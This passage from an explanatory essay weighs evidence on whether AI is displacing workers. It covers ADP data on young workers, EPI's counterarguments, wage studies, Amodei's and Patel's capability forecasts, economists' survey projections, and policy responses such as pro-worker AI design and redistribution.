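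| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Work from home | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder* attributed an earlier version of the result to the sharp rise in interest rates that began in 2022. Controlling for sensitivity to interest rates makes almost no difference, partly because the most sensitive jobs, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure. The control is imperfect because it relies on data from before 2020 and mainly captures effects on goods-producing industries. But the gap also kept widening after interest rates peaked, which counts against the interest-rate explanation.

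Controlling for education changes the estimate much more, cutting it in half. The data can't distinguish between two possible explanations. Pandemic disruption to schooling, or some other shock to graduates, may have caused much of the gap. Or AI may be especially good at the written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the control removes part of AI's effect.

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations was also diverging from that in the least exposed occupations before ChatGPT. It rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations up to mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The fall reversed the pandemic boom and left relative employment about 17 points below where it began.

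I'm not sure how well these results carry over to the whole country, and neither are the people who produced them.

In *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledged that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths was only about 2 points by 2024, and its margin of error included zero. ADP's sample leans toward larger firms and more exposed occupations, and the survey data end before the gap widened in 2025–2026.

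### EPI's evidence on graduates

EPI prefers a simpler explanation, that employers everywhere are hiring less. A post on hiring in its *Class of 2026* series shows that monthly hires fell from 4.1% of employment in early 2023 to 3.3% in early 2026, about the same as in 2013. Hiring fell less in the industries where young graduates tend to work than in the economy overall. The information sector, which many people watch for signs of AI's effects, has lost 8.5% of its jobs since 2023, but it employs only 2.3% of young graduates.

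A general slowdown hurts anyone looking for a first job, so it probably explains part of young workers' difficulty. It doesn't easily explain why young workers in AI-exposed occupations did worse than other young workers. Exposed jobs rely more on new graduates, who depend on hiring, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree.

In a later post in its *Class of 2026* series, the Economic Policy Institute compared young graduates with young people without degrees. The graduates' jobs were much more exposed to AI, yet unemployment had risen by similar amounts in both groups. EPI concluded that AI was unlikely to be driving the weakness in the job market. It also noted that 85% of young graduates work in broad occupational groups that have grown since 2023.

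Neither comparison can rule out the losses in the ADP data. The growth figures include workers of all ages, and a group as broad as "professional and related" can grow while employment among its youngest workers falls. Young people without degrees are also a poor stand-in for workers unaffected by AI, since 11.8% of them work in office and administrative support, compared with 9.9% of young graduates. In the ADP data, AI exposure made the most difference in occupations with few graduates and little difference where most workers have degrees, which supports EPI's suspicion that something besides AI is hurting graduates.

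EPI's figures are also averages over the 12 months to March 2026, so they are slow to reflect sudden changes. A change in the final month would have only a twelfth of its full effect on the average.

### Pay and labor's share of income

AI may affect wage inequality differently from earlier computers because exposure tends to be higher in better-paid work. Monroe (2025) noted in *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence* that this depends on how people use AI. If AI held down pay in exposed occupations, the gap between high-paid and low-paid occupations could narrow. Inequality within occupations could grow at the same time if AI helped experienced workers and hurt beginners.

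Studies of pay have so far produced conflicting results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay trends by age or exposure, but that measure excludes bonuses and stock, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) found the reverse pattern across 321 occupations, with real wage growth falling 6.7% in highly exposed occupations after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. The lowest earners did worst and top earners saw no significant change, which would widen inequality.

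The two studies measure different things. Edlich and Slok compared whole occupations, so their employment totals could easily mask a fall in jobs for the youngest workers. Their averages also can't show whether pay is diverging among people in the same occupation. Neither study separates inequality between occupations from inequality within them the way the 2013 paper did, so that test has no up-to-date result for AI.

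Pay data for exposed occupations can also miss people who never enter them. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compared new graduates by how exposed their college majors were. For the most exposed, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. A programming graduate who takes a job in a shop lowers the average earnings of programming graduates but doesn't affect the average pay of programmers. The paper's findings are therefore more direct evidence against EPI's reassuring account of graduates than the ADP pay data could provide.

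Labor's share of national income is an even less specific test. Bivens and Zipperer described income shifting from workers' pay toward profits in the decades after 1979, long before generative AI. A further fall in labor's share would therefore be weak evidence that AI was replacing workers, especially since an increase in employer power could also cause it.

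## Why do AI forecasters disagree about what past automation shows?

Current data can't show what much more capable AI would do to jobs, so forecasters often argue from past automation. They mostly agree about the history. Farm machinery displaced millions of workers, other industries grew, and living standards rose. Forecasters disagree about whether AI will leave other work for people to move into, and what that work will pay.

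### Writers who find the history reassuring

Shortly before ChatGPT came out in 2022, the economics blogger Noah Smith called Mishel and Bivens's reply to Acemoglu and Restrepo a "convincing rebuttal" in his Noahpinion post *American workers need lots and lots of robots*. His main reason was that places with more IT investment had not lost jobs. This is one of EPI's weaker points, since much IT spending isn't automation.

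Smith also cited newer studies from Canada, Spain and Japan, which found that companies and nursing homes with more robots hired more people. But studies of individual companies can miss jobs lost at rivals, a problem much like the one with local robot estimates. Suppose a furniture maker buys robots, cuts its prices and hires 10 people, while its rivals lose customers and lay off 15. The industry has lost 5 jobs, even though the company with robots added workers.

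Smith's national figures are better evidence against mass displacement up to 2022. The share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with jobs was close to its earlier peaks, and pay had been growing faster for low earners than for high earners. Smith granted that machines could in theory make workers obsolete, as they once did horses, but the 2022 figures can't show how likely that is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, reached a similar view of the past in *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ*, published in July 2013, four months before "Don't Blame the Robots". He argued that economies had found new work for displaced people for centuries, so automation was a poor explanation for the high unemployment of the time. But he thinks superhuman AI could kill everyone, so someone can take a reassuring view of past automation without making a reassuring forecast about AI.

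*Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2020), by Keller Scholl and Robin Hanson, used expert ratings of automation in 832 US job types from 1999 to 2019. Increases in automation did not predict changes in pay or employment. From this, Scholl and Hanson suggested that workers had little to fear even from an automation revolution. That forecast goes well beyond their evidence, because they found no such revolution in those 20 years.

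### Why Amodei expects AI to be different

The best-known case against relying on history comes from *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei agrees that AI probably isn't displacing many workers yet, and tells much the same story about farming as Mishel and Bivens. But he predicts that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and would "bet pretty strongly" against the labor market adjusting as it has before.

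In Amodei's account, machines usually start by taking over part of a job. If they do 90% of the work, each person can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. Whether people keep their jobs then depends on demand. For example, 100 website designers would all still be needed if customers wanted ten times as many websites, but 30 would be enough if customers wanted only three times as many.

Amodei expects AI to take over the last 10% too. AI companies look for tasks their models do badly and train the next models on them, often fixing a weakness within months. New kinds of work may not help displaced workers. Farmers could move into factories, but an AI with most human cognitive abilities would also be good at many of the new jobs. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law need similar abilities, so people who lose one of these jobs might find AI doing the others as well.

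Amodei also stresses the speed of progress, but accepts that speed by itself only makes the transition more painful. His argument therefore depends mostly on AI's breadth and on how quickly companies can fix its weaknesses. Past automation is a poor test of either, because no earlier machine could learn most kinds of office work.

Amodei adds that AI is overtaking less able workers first, and cites computers as a milder example of skill-biased technological change. He acknowledges in a footnote that economists dispute whether computers increased wage inequality, which is the subject of "Don't Blame the Robots". EPI could be right about computers without weakening Amodei's forecast much.

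In May, *Fortune* (2026) reported a more hopeful version of Amodei's views. He cited the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency can increase demand, and Amdahl's law, which holds that a system's slowest part limits its speed. If AI does most of a job quickly, the people doing the rest become the bottleneck, and their work becomes more valuable. *Fortune* treated this as a change of message, but the January essay had already described both effects as temporary, ending once machines can do nearly everything.

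Amodei also has a commercial interest in the forecast. According to *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* (In These Times, December 2026), Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public strongly implied a potential market of $40 trillion a year, a figure based largely on what knowledge workers earn. This interest is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

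### How soon could AI match human experts?

Amodei's forecast depends on AI continuing to improve quickly. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. But on November 13, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's progress in mathematics, from struggling with high-school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.

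On November 24, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) called the view that current models can already do all office work "totally wrong". Patel said that models still lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more skeptical. He doubts that AI could keep speeding up its own development for long without much more computing power and data. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, November 27, 2026) gives around 20% as his probability that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. In the conversation itself, he said 10% to 20% over the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, another participant in the debate, put the chance of an explosion before 2029 above 50%.

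These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, so evidence about wages since 1979 can't refute them. But they are a reason to question EPI's decision to treat AI as one more technological shock until proven otherwise. Even at Erdil's odds, EPI would need a plan in case that assumption is wrong.

### What economists expect

Economists as a group expect much less upheaval. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026, along with AI specialists, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, separates the economists' baseline forecasts from what they would expect if AI progressed rapidly.

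In the baseline, the economy grows by 2.5% a year, somewhat faster than in most official forecasts. Labor force participation, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, falls from 62.6% to about 58% by 2050.

In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI outperforms all software engineers and runs companies as well as highly competent chief executives, while robots do nearly all household and factory tasks faster than people. Economists gave this a 14% chance. If it happened, they expected growth of 3.5% a year and labor force participation of 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall in participation, or 10 million lost jobs. Their 80% range for participation in 2050 was wide, from 45.5% to 61%. They also expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 80% of the country's wealth.

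Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would progress. So even if Patel is right about 2030, economists might still not expect most people to stop working. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a review, likewise separates arguments about how fast AI will improve and spread from arguments about how many new jobs it will create.

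The economists are cautious partly because earlier technologies spread slowly. In Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article, Martha Gimbel of the Budget Lab at Yale pointed out that many hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have gone digital. Amodei replies that startups can help older companies adopt AI or take their customers, and that slow adoption only delays AI's effects. Both could be right, since a hospital that adopts technology slowly has far fewer competitors than a software company that does the same.

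The 14% figure may also be out of date, because the survey closed months before the advances that changed Patel's mind. A bigger limitation is that labor force participation doesn't measure pay, so somebody who loses a $40-an-hour job and takes one at $15 still counts as participating.

### Full employment at a low wage

AI could lower pay even at full employment. Suppose translators earn $40 an hour, and AI becomes able to do an hour of the same work, equally well, for $5. If total spending falls, the Federal Reserve and Congress can raise it again until everyone who wants a job can find one. But however low unemployment is, a firm that needs more translation won't pay a person much more than $5 for an hour of it.

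Some costs and preferences would raise that limit. If checking an hour of AI work costs $3, the firm might pay a person $8. If clients will also pay an extra $10 for a human translator, the firm might pay $18.

The example also assumes that AI is plentiful. If computing power were scarce and drug companies would pay $50 for the same hour of AI time, nobody would sell it to a translation firm for $5, and translators could keep earning $40. This is the argument from comparative advantage. It makes sense to use scarce AI where it is most useful and leave other work to people, even if AI is better at everything. But as companies build more data centers, competition should push the price of AI down toward the cost of running it. Amodei adds that if AI were thousands of times more productive than people, even the small costs of dealing with a person could outweigh the benefit of hiring one.

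The translators would look for other work, and their pay would depend on the demand for it and how many other displaced workers competed for it. Past economies usually created enough new work, but that didn't protect everyone. Tawil gives the example of hand weavers in the early nineteenth century, whose wages and employment fell sharply as mechanized looms spread.

The US federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, so an employer can't legally hire a translator for $5 an hour. Translators who couldn't do other work that paid at least the minimum would be out of work, even if people spent more on translation.

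Aggregate demand is therefore a good answer to the fear that automation will leave too little spending to employ everyone, but it answers the fear of falling wages only if people keep enough valuable tasks that AI can't do as cheaply.

### Could policy preserve well-paid tasks?

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that governments could encourage companies to build AI that creates such tasks. They compare two imaginary AI tools for aircraft maintenance, where mechanics' median pay was $79,000 in 2024. One tool guides untrained workers through each repair. Airlines might then hire more maintenance workers, but pay would fall because the mechanics' skills would no longer be scarce. The other tool trains mechanics to repair spacecraft, a growing field that needs new expertise.

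They describe five types of technology and consider only one, the type that creates new tasks, clearly good for workers. They think companies build too little of it, partly because replacing workers can let owners keep a larger share of profits, and partly because the AI industry is so focused on matching or exceeding all human abilities. Their nine policy proposals include using health and education spending to encourage better tools, changing how taxes treat investment, and giving workers more say. They agree with EPI that policy matters, but think it should change how the technology is designed.

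Acemoglu and his co-authors doubt that AI able to do most human work is close. They argue that AI is often better suited to helping experts, because a tool that replaces someone has to be nearly flawless, while an expert can catch the mistakes of a tool that assists them. That standard for replacement may be too high, since people make mistakes too, and an employer might accept a somewhat worse result for an eighth of the price.

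More than six in ten US workers in 2018 had job specialties that didn't exist in 1940. This is strong evidence that economies create new work, but no machine of that period could have learned most of those specialties as quickly as people did. Steering AI toward creating new tasks for people will help workers less if the next model can do those tasks too.

### How much paid work can AI already do?

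The Remote Labor Index, created by Mazeika and colleagues, gives a rough idea of how many tasks are at risk. They gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a 41.3% success rate for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

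This is a large increase in the paid work that AI can do, and it weakens any argument that assumes AI will remain an unreliable helper. But the index doesn't measure displacement. A client with 100 such projects would get about 41 good results without knowing which ones, and would have to pay someone to check all 100 and redo the other 59. Cheaper projects might also lead clients to order more. And the index covers only remote freelance work, so it leaves out most nursing, construction and teaching.

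### What if EPI is wrong?

In 2017, Mishel and Bivens allowed for something like the $5 example. In a note to their report for the Economic Policy Institute, they wrote that stronger bargaining power would work only if institutions mattered in setting wages and automation had not made workers "obsolete at living wages." They thought the evidence clearly supported both conditions. If technology made some workers unemployable at a living wage, they wrote, policies like a universal basic income might be the only way to provide them with an income.

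The second condition may not hold if Amodei's forecast is right. Unions could still win higher pay for nurses while translators had almost no bargaining power. Current data mostly show weak hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI, and don't show that AI has made large numbers of workers obsolete.

In the notes to its May webinar, the Economic Policy Institute (2026) also considered what to do if AI caused unprecedented job losses and made labor less valuable. It argued that whoever owned the AI, or the businesses it made more productive, would benefit while everyone else lost, so "Ownership has to be redistributed." A basic income would give people money every year without changing ownership, but governments could later cut the payments. Shares in AI companies would give people a direct claim on the profits but also expose them to losses.

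In response, Amodei favors higher taxes on the rich, possibly including a special tax on AI companies. EPI and Amodei therefore disagree much more about how likely this future is than about whether it would require redistribution.

About 72% of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues supported a retraining program and 37% supported a universal basic income, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. They expected retraining to raise labor force participation by 1 percentage point in the scenario where AI progresses rapidly. Retraining could do little for wages unless there were still well-paid tasks to train people for.
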